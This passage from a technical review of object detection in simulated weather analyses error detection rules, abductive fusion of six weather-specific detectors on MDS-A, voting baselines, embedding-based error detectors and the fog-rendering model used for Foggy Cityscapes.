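Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, worked out exactly how much a rule changes precision:

change in precision = K × (E − (1 − P))

E, the rule's confidence, is the error rate among the flagged detections. P is the precision before filtering, so 1 − P is the error rate among all detections of the class. K is the ratio of flagged to unflagged detections.

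The formula follows from counting. If a rule flags a share s of the detections, the remaining correct detections make up P − s(1 − E) of the original total, and all remaining detections make up 1 − s. Dividing the first share by the second gives the new precision. Subtracting P and simplifying gives the change in precision, s/(1 − s) × (E − (1 − P)). The pedestrian rule flags 25 detections and leaves 125, so K, which equals s/(1 − s), is 0.2, and the change is 0.2 × (0.64 − 0.20) = 0.088. Precision rises from 0.80 to 0.888, which matches the direct count of 111 correct detections out of 125.

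Precision therefore rises if and only if the flagged detections are wrong more often than the detector's detections overall. This holds for any detector and any condition. Shakarian and colleagues stress that their proof doesn't assume the conditions are independent of the errors or of one another. Xi and colleagues' earlier version had left this unclear.

The loss of recall has a similar formula:

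loss of recall = (1 − E) × s × R / P

The product (1 − E) × s is the share of all detections that are both flagged and correct. Multiplying by R/P converts this to a share of true objects. For the pedestrian rule, the result is 0.36 × 0.167 × 0.60/0.80 = 0.045, just under the limit of 0.05.

### Conditions that survive a change of weather

Engineers learn the rules in one kind of weather and use them in another, so a condition is useful only if it still indicates errors after the change. Shakarian and colleagues call a condition "error detecting" for a given detector, class and distribution if precision when the condition holds is no higher than overall precision. A condition is distribution-invariant over a set of distributions if it is error detecting in all of them.

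Some error detection rules can hold in any weather. For example, if a model gives an object two labels that can't both be true, at least one is wrong. The MDS-A examples are less certain to hold. Heavy fog or dust could wash out the green in a real tree, and the color condition would then flag correct detections. The overlap condition, by contrast, may work better in bad weather, because a falling leaf in front of a car can produce a false pedestrian box on top of a vehicle box.

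A condition can also stop being useful even if the error rate among the detections it flags stays the same. Suppose half of those detections are wrong. For the MDS-A detector trained without weather effects, discarding them would raise precision on familiar images, where a quarter of all its detections are wrong, but lower it on test set 2, where 84% are wrong. In practice, the error rate among flagged detections would probably rise in bad weather too, but an engineer would need labeled images from the new conditions to check whether it rises enough for the condition to remain useful.

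### Why relabeling is harder than flagging

Xi and colleagues also learn correction rules, which assign a prediction a new class instead of discarding it when the model predicted a certain class and a certain condition holds. These rules helped their GPS classifiers much less than the detection rules did. In one experiment, the detection rules found errors in a convolutional network's output with an error F1 of 0.984. But applying the full set of rules left that type of network's overall accuracy at 0.755 and raised that of another model, LRCN, only from 0.747 to 0.760.

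Shakarian and colleagues explain that relabeling errors is harder than flagging them because a well-trained model already assigns the most likely class. Suppose that among 100 flagged pedestrian detections, 40 are pedestrians, 30 are vehicles and 30 are patches of empty road. Flagging them all as errors is right 60 times. Relabeling them all as vehicles is right only 30 times, fewer than the 40 that were already correct. They prove that if the new label is right less often than the model's existing predictions of that class, relabeling cannot raise the precision of that class. If vehicle precision were 0.75, for example, adding this group, which is only 30% vehicles, would lower it.

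To do better, a correction rule needs information that separates the vehicles from the pedestrians within the flagged group, such as the output of another model. Object detectors also produce ghost detections, such as a box around a patch of empty road, which no new label can correct.

### The rules on MDS-A

Ngu and colleagues used only detection rules on MDS-A. They ran DetRuleLearn for each of the six detectors and applied the resulting rules to the three mixed-weather test sets, giving 18 pairs of detector and test set. The table shows the values before and after applying the rules for the nine pairs that changed.

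| Test set | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No effect | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.27 → 0.25 | 0.31 → 0.36 |
| 1 | Snow | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.50 | 0.57 → 0.55 |
| 1 | Dust | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| 2 | No effect | 0.16 → 0.54 | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.21 |
| 2 | Snow | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.26 → 0.25 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| 2 | Dust | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
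| 3 | No effect | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.41 → 0.41 |
| 3 | Snow | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.56 |
| 3 | Dust | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.47 → 0.43 | 0.52 → 0.50 |

The rules did not change precision, recall or F1 for the maple-leaf, rain and fog detectors on any of the three sets. Across all 18 pairs of detector and set, including these nine, F1 rose in 2, fell in 4 and stayed the same in 12. Ngu and colleagues correctly conclude that the rules improve precision while mostly maintaining F1, but many of the unchanged F1 scores come from detectors on which the rules had no visible effect.

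The large gains all belong to the no-effect detector. If the published figures pool all four classes, they give a rough estimate of how many detections its rules flagged. The detector's precision on test set 1 was 0.35, so of every 100 detections, 35 were correct and 65 were wrong. Recall fell from 0.27 to 0.25 with the rules, so about 35 × 0.25/0.27 = 32 correct detections remained. These made up 62% of the remaining detections, so about 52 remained. The rules had therefore flagged about 48, about 45 of them wrong and 3 correct. Shakarian and colleagues' formula gives the same result. K is 0.48/0.52, or about 0.9, and the flagged group is about 95% wrong against 65% overall, a difference of 0.30. The formula therefore gives a precision rise of 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27, which matches the observed rise.

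On test set 2, the same calculation gives about 72 flagged detections per 100, nearly all of them wrong. Over the whole set, the number of wrong boxes falls from about 9,000 to about 1,400, while recall drops by roughly one percentage point. This is a great improvement for an operator who has to look at every box.

But even after filtering, the no-effect detector has an F1 of only 0.36 on test set 1, while the snow detector reaches 0.57 without any rules. Anyone who has the other five detectors would use one of them instead. The result is more useful to someone whose only detector was trained on clear-weather images.

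Ngu and colleagues highlight that recall fell much less than the 0.5 that ε allowed. The largest loss in the table is 0.05. This is weaker support for the method than it seems, because in 11 of the 18 pairs the detector's recall started below 0.5 and couldn't have fallen by that much. Also, ε limits the loss only on the data used for learning and doesn't guarantee the same limit in different weather. Xi and colleagues tested the limit more directly by varying ε on test data that resembled the training data. Recall never fell by more than ε, and often fell by much less.

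### When discarding detections raises F1

The snow detector's precision rose on test set 1, but its F1 fell. To see why, write F1 in terms of counts. If a detector returns N detections, C of them correct, and there are G true objects, then

F1 = 2C / (N + G)

Now discard a group of g detections, k of them correct. The new F1 is 2(C − k) / (N − g + G). Comparing the two fractions and cancelling the common terms shows that F1 rises only if

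k/g < C / (N + G) = F1/2

So discarding a group of detections raises F1 only if the share that are correct is below half the current F1. In the earlier street example, F1 was 0.67 and the filter removed two wrong boxes and one correct one. One third of the removed boxes were correct, which is half of 0.67, so F1 did not change.

The snow detector's F1 on test set 1 is 0.57, so discarding a group of detections raises F1 only if less than 28.5% of the group is correct. The detector's rules flagged about 12 of every 100 detections, and 44% of those flagged were correct. Discarding them raised precision, because 59% of the detector's output as a whole was correct, but it did not raise F1.

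The same calculation accounts for the other pairs:

| Test set | Detector | Flagged per 100 detections | Share of flagged that are correct | Half of F1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No effect | 48 | 0.05 | 0.155 | rose |
| 1 | Snow | 12 | 0.44 | 0.285 | fell |
| 1 | Dust | 12 | 0.45 | 0.285 | fell |
| 2 | No effect | 72 | 0.02 | 0.075 | rose |
| 2 | Snow | 10 | 0.17 | 0.16 | unchanged |
| 2 | Dust | 10 | 0.17 | 0.16 | unchanged |
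| 3 | No effect | 34 | 0.21 | 0.205 | unchanged |
| 3 | Snow | 9 | 0.42 | 0.285 | fell |
| 3 | Dust | 12 | 0.43 | 0.26 | fell |

The shares are approximate, especially on test set 2, because Ngu and colleagues round to two decimal places. A reported recall loss of 0.01 could be anywhere between 0 and 0.02.

The criterion becomes harder to meet as a detector gets worse. At an F1 of 0.15, more than 92% of a group's detections must be wrong before discarding the group raises F1. The no-effect detector's rules met the criterion because so many of its detections were false. Raising F1 by discarding detections is always harder than raising precision, because half of F1 is always less than precision.

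The snow detector's rules fell short because their conditions missed most of the wrong detections. Of every 100 detections, 41 were wrong, and the learned rules caught about 7 of those. A perfect filter would have removed all 41 and kept recall at 0.55, for an F1 of 0.71.

A smaller ε might have avoided some of the losses. Leiva and colleagues varied ε on test set 1 and found that, as expected, precision rose and recall fell as ε increased. Xi and colleagues noticed that F1 peaked at different values of ε for different classes, and they point out that each class could have its own ε. On a search-and-rescue drone, an engineer could set a very small ε for pedestrians and a larger one for trees, so that the rules discard more tree detections. Ngu and colleagues report results only for ε = 0.5.

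### Learning from the detector's own training images

Ngu and colleagues learned the rules from the same images they had used to train the detectors. This needs no extra labels and no images of the new weather. But a detector probably makes fewer mistakes on its training images than on any others, so DetRuleLearn has few errors to learn from. Those errors may also differ from the ones the detector makes in the new weather. For example, the no-effect detector's training images contain no leaves or snowflakes, so it can't have mistaken any for pedestrians there.

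The rules caught about 70% of the detector's errors on test set 1 and 85% on test set 2, probably because their conditions are general. For example, a condition on color or overlap can flag a leaf on a car as a false pedestrian even if no leaf appeared in training. This is encouraging evidence that hand-written conditions can work in weather that was not used to develop the detector or the rules. However, the evidence comes from one detector in one simulated city, and that detector made an unusually large number of errors to catch.

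The rules did nothing for the maple-leaf, rain and fog detectors, most likely because DetRuleLearn returned no rules for these three, or returned rules whose conditions almost never held in the test images. This is an inference, as Ngu and colleagues don't list the rules that each detector received. A shortage of errors in the test sets can't be the reason, because on test set 1 the rain and fog detectors have a precision of 0.60 and 0.56, about the same as the snow detector's 0.59.

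The learner could have returned no conditions for at least two reasons. First, a condition that held for most correct detections in the training images would have exceeded even a budget of 0.5, as might happen if fog left hardly any box looking green. Second, the software may have applied a stricter test than the published steps. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion* describes the learner as choosing conditions that meet a precision criterion, and if a detector makes very few errors on its training images, perhaps no condition would pass. In that case, the detectors that fit their training images best would get the least protection, however badly they did in new weather.

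Xi and colleagues define the method for any labeled data, so the rules need not be learned from the training images. The 100 held-out images that come with each MDS-A training set would be an obvious alternative. Based on the published scores, the no-effect detector makes about 260 wrong detections on its held-out set. That isn't many to divide among four classes, but they are errors on images the detector has not memorized. The held-out images would still show only familiar weather, and measuring the rules' effect in that weather would then require new images.

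Labels from the new environment would help more. Xi and colleagues trained their GPS classifiers without two of the five kinds of travel, walking and driving, then gave the rule learner some examples of both. With 20% of those examples, overall accuracy rose by 17 to 18%, to 0.65, for all three models, with no change to the models. That experiment introduced new classes, whereas MDS-A keeps the classes and changes the weather, so the gain may not be the same size. An engineer could test this on MDS-A by learning rules from a few dozen labeled mixed-weather images and scoring those rules on the rest.

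## Combining six weather-specific detectors on MDS-A

A rule that discards detections can't recover an object that the detector missed, but a second detector may have found it. Leiva and colleagues therefore run all six MDS-A detectors on every image and combine their output, to regain some of the recall that error detection rules lose. They published the method in March 2026 in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI. An August 2026 preprint with the same first author, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, repeats the test with newer detectors and a different kind of rule.

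### Choosing which outputs to accept

Abduction means reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that explains them, as when a mechanic infers a flat battery from a car that won't start. On MDS-A, the observations are six lists of detections that partly contradict one another, and a hypothesis is a choice of which detector-class pairs to trust. One such pair covers everything the fog detector labels as a vehicle. Six detectors and four classes make 24 pairs, so there are about 17 million possible hypotheses.

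Consistency comes from a single piece of background knowledge, that an object can't belong to two of the four classes. If the accepted pairs make the same object both a vehicle and a pedestrian, that is a conflict. The method first applies each detector's error detection rules, at a strictness set by ε, and then solves

maximize Pred(H) subject to Inc(H) ≤ δ

where H is the set of accepted pairs, Pred(H) is the number of labels they give to objects, and Inc(H) is the rate of conflicts. The budget δ lies between 0 and 1.

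The preprint gives two reasons for maximizing the number of labels. The first is the need for high recall. The second is that a well-trained detector is usually right, so a good explanation should assume few errors. The second reason is weak in bad weather, when most of a detector's output can be wrong.

Leiva and colleagues solve the problem exactly with an integer program, an optimization whose variables take only whole values, here 0 or 1. For detector f, class c and object ω:

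- A(c,ω) is 1 if the object receives the class.
- Elim(f,c) is 1 if the program rejects the pair.
- X(ω,f,c) is 1 if the program uses that detector's label for that object.
- Con(ω,c,c′) is 1 if the object has two conflicting labels.

The program maximizes the sum of all A(c,ω) under five main constraints:

1. X(ω,f,c) ≤ 1 − Elim(f,c), so the program can't use a label from a rejected pair.
2. A(c,ω) is 1 exactly when the program uses at least one detection that gives the object that label.
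3. A(c,ω) + A(c′,ω) − 1 ≤ Con(ω,c,c′), so two incompatible labels on an object count as a conflict.
4. The sum of A(c,ω) over the classes is at least 1, so every object receives a label.
5. The sum of all conflicts is at most δ times the sum of all labels.

Integer programs can take a long time to solve, so Leiva and colleagues also offer a greedy search. It goes through the 24 pairs once. For each pair, it tries 11 values of ε between 0.01 and 1 and picks the one that adds the most labels without exceeding the conflict budget. If every value would exceed the budget, it skips the pair. The search takes at most 264 checks, and each pair can have its own ε.

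Either method may leave an object with two labels. A tie-breaker then keeps the label with the highest confidence score.

### Three detectors and two objects

Suppose three detectors look at a van and a person, and the error detection rules flag nothing:

| Object | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van | vehicle (0.9) | vehicle (0.7) | pedestrian (0.6) |
| Person | no box | no box | pedestrian (0.8) |

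The program can accept or reject three pairs, A-vehicle, B-vehicle and C-pedestrian. Accepting all three gives three labels, "vehicle" and "pedestrian" for the van and "pedestrian" for the person. The van's two labels make one conflict. With δ = 0.4 the budget is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 conflicts, so the program accepts all three pairs. The tie-breaker then keeps "vehicle" for the van because 0.9 is higher than 0.6, and both objects end up with the right label.

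With δ = 0.1, the program has to remove the conflict. Rejecting C-pedestrian would leave the person without a label, which constraint 4 forbids. Rejecting A-vehicle and B-vehicle leaves two labels and no conflict, but the van is then labeled a pedestrian, although two of the three detectors classified it correctly. The objective counts labels and does not include confidence or the number of detectors that agree.

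The constraints also permit a better solution. X does not have to be 1 when the program accepts a pair, so the program can accept C-pedestrian and still ignore it for the van. This also gives two labels and no conflict. Both solutions score 2, so the objective does not rank the correct one higher.

The greedy search's result depends on the order of the pairs. If it starts with detector A, it labels the van a vehicle, and B then adds nothing. Adding C-pedestrian would give the van a conflicting label, so the search tries stricter values of ε. Error detection rules can help the combination here if one of these values removes C's box on the van but keeps its box on the person, because both objects then get the right label. Otherwise, the person gets no label. If the search starts with C, it labels both objects pedestrians and then rejects A and B.

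Voting is the usual alternative, and it comes in several forms:

- **Plurality** takes the most common label among the detectors that returned a box for the object. It gets both objects right.
- **Quorum** also requires more than half of the detectors to have returned a box. It drops the person, whom only one detector found.
- **Strict voting** counts "no box" as a vote, so the person loses by two votes to one.

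### Results with the DETR detectors

Leiva and colleagues tested the method on 15 sets of mixed weather, using the original six DETR detectors. The table gives F1 for five of the sets and the mean across all 15.

| Test set | Best single detector | Majority vote | Greedy search with tie-breaker | Integer program with tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDS-A_1 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| MDS-A_2 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
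| UM_1 (strong rain) | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| HUM_1 (very strong rain) | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| AM_1 (all five effects very strong) | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Mean of 15 sets | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The integer program has the highest F1 on every set. Its average relative gain over the best single detector is 13.6% in F1 and 16.6% in accuracy. Both percentages describe the same improvement, because accuracy here is correct detections divided by the total of correct detections, wrong detections and missed objects, which equals F1/(2 − F1).

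The gains vary a lot. The program adds 0.01 to F1 on MDS-A_1 and 0.12 on HUM_1. On AM_1, F1 rises by 17%, but only from 0.18 to 0.21, so the combined output is still mostly wrong or missing. The greedy search is less reliable; it beats the best single detector on eight sets, ties on three and loses on four.

Removing the tie-breaker lowers the greedy search's F1 by 10 to 17%. Without it, the search beats the best single detector on only one of the 15 sets, HUM_1. So most of the search's advantage comes from choosing the more confident label, which requires no abduction.

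For the integer program, removing the tie-breaker changed nothing on any set. This is surprising, because a program that maximizes labels should use the conflicts it is allowed to give some objects two labels, which the tie-breaker would then resolve. Leiva and colleagues suggest that the program's solutions were already consistent. Another possible explanation is that their printed constraint 5 caps the number of conflicts at δ itself, and only the later preprint multiplies δ by the number of labels. Conflicts come in whole numbers, so the printed version allows none when δ is below 1. But F1 on MDS-A_1 did change with δ and was best when δ was between 0.1 and 0.3, so the software may not have followed the printed formula.

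The choice of settings may also inflate the reported F1. Leiva and colleagues tried 11 values each of δ and ε and refer to "the chosen optimal δ values", but they don't describe separate data for choosing them. If they picked the values that scored best on each test set, an operator who has to fix the settings in advance should expect a lower F1. The single-detector baseline also benefits from hindsight, because it uses the best of the six detectors for each test set. The average single detector has an F1 of only 0.35.

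### The majority vote in the DETR study

The vote's scores in this study are very low and inconsistent with each other. On MDS-A_1 its F1 is 0.28 and its accuracy is 0.34, but accuracy in this sense can never be higher than F1, and an F1 of 0.28 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.16. The vote's accuracy is too high for its F1 on all 15 sets, while the other columns match the formula relating the two scores, up to rounding.

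Averaging over classes or images could explain a modest mismatch, but not an accuracy above F1. If the accuracy figures are correct, the vote's mean F1 would be about 0.29 instead of 0.20, still far below the integer program's 0.47. But on MDS-A_2, the vote's F1 would be 0.36, higher than the best single detector's and almost equal to the program's.

Leiva and colleagues say only that the vote selects the most common class across the models. If "no box" counted as a class, the vote would have dropped many objects that only one or two detectors found, like the person in the toy case. This would explain why the vote did worse than the average single detector on every set. The results with the newer detectors show that the choice of voting rule matters a great deal.

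### Results with the ViT detectors

For the preprint, the team trained six new detectors, again one per weather condition. Each uses a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and processes them with a transformer, followed by the second stage of Faster R-CNN. The ViTs had already been trained to fill in hidden patches of ordinary photographs. The team fine-tuned each detector for 3,000 steps with one image per step, and kept only detections with a confidence of at least 0.7. This time they compared four forms of voting, including plurality voting with and without using confidence to break ties.

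| Test set | Best single detector | Plurality vote | Quorum vote | Greedy search with tie-breaker | Integer program with tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDS-A_1 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| MDS-A_2 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| MDS-A_3 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| AM_1 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Mean of 15 sets | 0.55 | 0.636 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.632 |

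Combining the detectors with the integer program still helps, giving a mean F1 about 15% above that of the best single detector, similar to the gain with DETR. But plurality voting, which the program beat by a large margin in the DETR study, does just as well here, with a mean F1 of 0.636 against the program's 0.632. To two decimal places, the program beats voting on one set, trails it on five and ties with it on nine.

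The form of voting explains much of this. Quorum and strict voting both average 0.46, slightly below the 0.48 of the average single detector, because they discard objects that few detectors found. Plurality and the abductive methods keep an object even if only one detector boxed it. They start from the same boxes and keep nearly all the objects, so they can differ only in which label they choose when detectors disagree.

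The team also calculated a ceiling for each set, the score of a hypothetical combiner that picks the correct label whenever at least one of the six detectors returned it. Plurality and the abductive methods come close to this ceiling. A better way to choose among the same detections would therefore add little, and most of the remaining loss comes from objects that all six detectors missed or mislabeled.

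The methods differ so little in F1 that an operator could choose between them on speed. The greedy search took 2 to 20 seconds for a whole test set on ordinary processors, and the integer program took 264 to 349 seconds. The operator also has to run all six detectors on every image, whichever method combines them.

The two studies rank the three original test sets differently by difficulty. With DETR, MDS-A_2 is by far the hardest for both Ngu and colleagues and Leiva and colleagues. With ViT, it is the easiest of the three and MDS-A_3 is the hardest. A new type of detector could in principle cause this, but the two studies rank the BM and AM sets identically within each family. The results for the original sets would also agree if the numbers of sets 2 and 3 had been swapped. Such a swap would not affect the averages over 15 sets, but it would make any comparison of a single set across the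 two studies wrong.

The preprint also covers a label-flip attack, in which an attacker makes three of the six detectors return the same wrong class for an object. When the attacker does this to 90% of the objects, mean F1 is 0.42 for the integer program and 0.35 for plurality voting.

### An error detector built from embeddings

Hand-written conditions such as "the box is off the street" require someone to know what kinds of errors to expect. The preprint replaces them with a condition learned from each detector's training images. This condition uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes before producing its output. The ViT detectors produce an embedding of 1,024 numbers for each detection, and detections that the network processes similarly tend to have similar embeddings.

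The method builds an error detector for each pair of detector and class as follows.

1. Collect the embeddings of the detector's training detections, separately for each class.
2. Divide each class into three clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns every embedding to the nearest of three centers, moves each center to the mean of its cluster, and repeats until the centers settle. The three centers serve as prototypes of the class. A class needs more than one because, for example, vehicles look different from different angles.
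3. For each detection, calculate the distance from its embedding to all the prototypes. Four classes with three prototypes each give 12 distances.
4. Train a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to estimate from the 12 distances the probability that the detection is wrong.

Suppose a detection labeled "vehicle" lies far from all three vehicle prototypes and close to a prototype of the nature class. If such detections were mostly wrong in training, the forest gives this one a high error probability. The rule learner then chooses a threshold, and the rule flags every detection with an error probability above it. A larger ε lowers the threshold, so the rule flags more detections.

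Averaged over the six detectors, four classes and 15 test sets, this error detector has a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.19. For every 100 wrong detections, it flags 19, along with about 7 correct ones. It works best for the no-effect detector, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.25, and worst for the snow detector, with a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.13.

Recall may be low partly because the forests learn only from training images. If the network represents a falling leaf the same way it represents a pedestrian, the leaf's embedding should lie near the pedestrian prototypes, so the distances won't reveal the error. The method can detect objects whose features are unusual, but it uses the same features that led the detector to the wrong answer.

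### How much the rules contribute

The team compared the learned rules with hand-written ones, keeping the abduction step the same. Final F1 was almost identical, differing by at most 0.0018 on any listed set. On MDS-A_1, it was 0.7538 with the learned rules and 0.7534 with the hand-written ones.

But the two kinds of rule flag very different detections. On MDS-A_1 with ε = 0.5, the learned rules flagged 3,752 detections and the hand-written rules flagged 5,326. Only 405 detections were flagged by both, or 4.7% of all flagged detections.

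The preprint presents the equal F1 as evidence that learned rules can replace hand-written ones with no loss in performance. The scores would also be likely to match if neither set of rules had much effect on the final result, which is plausible for two reasons. First, with six detectors, removing one detector's correct label often changes nothing because another detector has given the object the same label. Second, the objective favors weak rules, since it rewards the number of labels and stricter rules remove more of them. The greedy search will normally choose the smallest ε unless it needs a larger one to stay within the conflict budget.

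Neither study reports running the same combiner with the rules turned off, which would be the direct test. The smallest ε in the DETR study, 0.01, does not turn the rules off. It limits only the loss of correct detections, so a rule could still discard many wrong ones.

The indirect evidence on filtering is mixed. Plurality voting apparently uses the unfiltered detections, and it matches the integer program with rules. In the DETR study, however, the integer program had its best F1 on MDS-A_1 with ε between 0.1 and 0.5, not at the lowest value, which suggests that some filtering was useful there.

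Combining the learned and hand-written rules lowered F1, whether by union or by intersection. On AM_1, F1 was 0.342 with the learned rules, 0.344 with the hand-written rules, 0.330 with the union and 0.329 with the intersection. The preprint attributes the drop to excessive filtering. That makes sense for a union, which discards every detection that either kind of rule flags. An intersection should discard only detections that both flag, and with so little overlap its F1 would be close to that of a run without rules. In that case, either kind of rule alone would raise F1 by about 0.01 on this set. But if "intersection" refers to the detections that both kinds of rule keep, it filters as heavily as a union of the flags, and we can't infer from it what F1 would be without rules.

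A complete comparison would include the integer program and plurality voting, each with and without rules, to show whether the rules help, whether the abduction helps, and whether the benefit of either depends on the other. It should also include a combiner that takes the most confident label for each object, which is not among the preprint's ten methods.

### Ground truth in the evaluations

All these combiners depend on identifying which boxes belong to the same object. If two detectors each return a box near a parked van, their labels can be compared only after both boxes have been matched to the van. Leiva and colleagues assume that every object has a unique name shared by all the detectors. For the preprint, the team assigned these names by matching detections to the ground-truth boxes at an IoU of at least 0.5.

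A drone in use has no ground truth, so its software would have to compare the detected boxes with one another, which is harder. If a true box is 10 by 10 pixels, and two detections of the same size are 3 pixels too far left and 3 pixels too far right, each has an IoU of 70/130 = 0.54 with the true box, so the evaluation assigns both to the same object. Their IoU with each other is only 40/160 = 0.25, so software that requires 0.5 would treat them as two objects and output a duplicate. Lowering the threshold would merge some of these pairs, but it would also merge detections of different people who stand close together.

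Ghost detections, which match no true object, are a more serious problem. According to the main text of the preprint, the team removed all of them before combining the detectors, so that the only false positives left were wrong labels. The supplement describes the matching differently, with unmatched detections kept as separate objects. But the list of future work includes detecting false positives "without an oracle", meaning without access to the correct answers, which supports the main text.

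Removing ghosts takes away the errors that consistency is least able to catch. If one detector labels a falling leaf as a pedestrian and the other five detect nothing there, the label conflicts with no other label. Accepting it adds 1 to the objective, and constraint 4 requires the program to label every object that remains after the error detection rules are applied, so only one of those rules could remove the ghost. Six detectors together can also produce more ghosts than any one alone.

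Ghosts could lower F1 substantially. Suppose there are 10,000 true objects, and the combined output gives 6,000 of them the right label and 1,000 a wrong one. F1 is 2 × 6,000 / (7,000 + 10,000) = 0.71. If the output also contained 5,000 ghosts, F1 would be 12,000 / 22,000 = 0.55. The preprint doesn't give the number of ghosts in the ViT detectors' combined output on MDS-A, so it could be smaller or larger than 5,000.

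Removing the ghosts also affects the comparison between methods. Quorum and strict voting require detectors to agree, which loses true objects but would also remove many ghosts. With the ghosts already gone, these methods lose the same recall but gain little precision. The rules are also at a disadvantage, because the random forests learned from training errors that included ghosts, but the evaluation removed the ghosts before the rules could flag any. The finding that the rules add little to final F1 may therefore hold only for wrong labels.

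Ghosts count in one of the preprint's tests. That test uses DroneVehicle, a collection of real drone photographs taken in pairs, one in visible light and one in infrared. The team trained one detector on each kind of image and tested both on a mixture of 500 images.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared detector alone | 0.871 | 0.558 | 0.680 |
| Plurality vote | 0.785 | 0.588 | 0.672 |
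| Integer program with tie-breaker | 0.792 | 0.584 | 0.672 |
| Quorum vote | 0.962 | 0.484 | 0.644 |

Combining the two detectors found more objects but also added enough wrong boxes to push F1 slightly below that of the infrared detector alone. The two detectors almost never disagreed about a class, so the abduction had almost no conflicts to resolve. The quorum vote, which here keeps a box only if both detectors return it, raised precision to 0.962. This test doesn't involve weather, and two detectors provide fewer predictions to choose from than six, so it can't show how the MDS-A results would change if ghosts counted. An evaluation on MDS-A that counted ghosts could test intermediate requirements, such as agreement between any two of the six detectors.

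## Weather effects added to real photographs

A game engine renders everything in an MDS-A image, including the streets. Another way to simulate weather is to edit a labeled photograph taken on a clear day so that the scene looks foggy, rainy or snowy. The cars, road surfaces and pedestrians in the edited image are real. The bounding boxes from the clear photograph still apply, so nobody has to find and label cars in fog.

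### The fog formula

The standard optical model of daytime fog works on each pixel separately:

I = J · t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

- J is the pixel's color in the clear photograph, and I is its color in the foggy version.
- A is the atmospheric light, the pale grey of the fog itself. It is the same for the whole image.
- d is the distance in metres from the camera to whatever the pixel shows.
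- β, the attenuation coefficient, sets the thickness of the fog.
- t, the transmission, is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.

With β = 0.02 per metre, t is exp(−1) = 0.37 at 50 m and exp(−2) = 0.14 at 100 m. Contrast is multiplied by t. If a dark car has a brightness of 0.2 and the road around it 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, they differ by 0.4 in clear air, but in this fog by 0.15 at 50 m and 0.05 at 100 m.

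Unlike AirSim's fog setting, β has a physical meaning. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 0.05, which is about 3/β, so a β of 0.02 gives a visibility of about 150 m.

The formula needs a depth map, which gives a distance for every pixel and which an ordinary photograph doesn't have. It uses a single β for the whole image, so it can't reproduce drifting banks of fog, and a single A, so it can't show how headlights and street lamps light the fog around them at night. It also leaves the road dry and the lens free of drops. In real fog, the camera adds its noise after the fog has weakened the light, so distant objects are faint and grainy. The formula instead weakens the photograph's own noise along with everything else, which may make faint objects easier to detect than they would be in a real foggy photograph.

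### Foggy Cityscapes

The best-known use of the formula is Foggy Cityscapes, by Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*. Its starting point is Cityscapes, a collection of labeled street photographs from a car with two cameras side by side. Nearby objects shift more between the left and right pictures than distant ones, so software can estimate distance from the shift. The raw estimates have large holes and many errors, which Sakaridis and colleagues repaired in four steps:

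1. Discard the distance of any pixel whose color disagrees with the matching pixel in the other picture.
2. Divide the photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar color, and fit a flat surface to each patch that has enough valid distances.
3. Give every other patch the surface of a patch that is close by and similar in color.
4. Compute t from the completed distances and smooth it, keeping the outlines of objects sharp.

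They made five versions of the dataset:

| β (per metre) | Visibility | t at 50 m | t at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Sunny photographs were a problem because they had sharp shadows, which real fog would remove. The software also sometimes took the fog's color from a pixel that did not show sky. Of the 3,475 finely labeled photographs, only 550 had an overcast sky and a correct fog color. Sakaridis and colleagues put these into a "refined" set. They also added fog to another 20,000 photographs without selecting them this way.

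Training on the rendered fog helped somewhat in real fog. They fine-tuned Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, on the refined images with β = 0.005 and tested it on 33 photographs of real fog. Average precision rose from 30.5 to 35.3 for cars but stayed at 10.3 for people. They don't report results for a detector fine-tuned the same way on the clear versions of those images, so part of the gain for cars may come from the extra training rather than the fog.

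Later researchers have used Foggy Cityscapes mainly to test detectors that adapt to fog without new labels. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) lists two examples. One method raised mAP in the rendered fog from 18.8 to 27.6, and the other raised it from 23.4 to 42.3, close to the 45.6 of a reference detector trained with labels for the foggy images. Both methods train on unlabeled images with fog rendered by the same formula as in the test images, so their scores show how well a detector can adapt to that kind of fog and are weaker evidence of how well it would handle patchy fog or fog at night.

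### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

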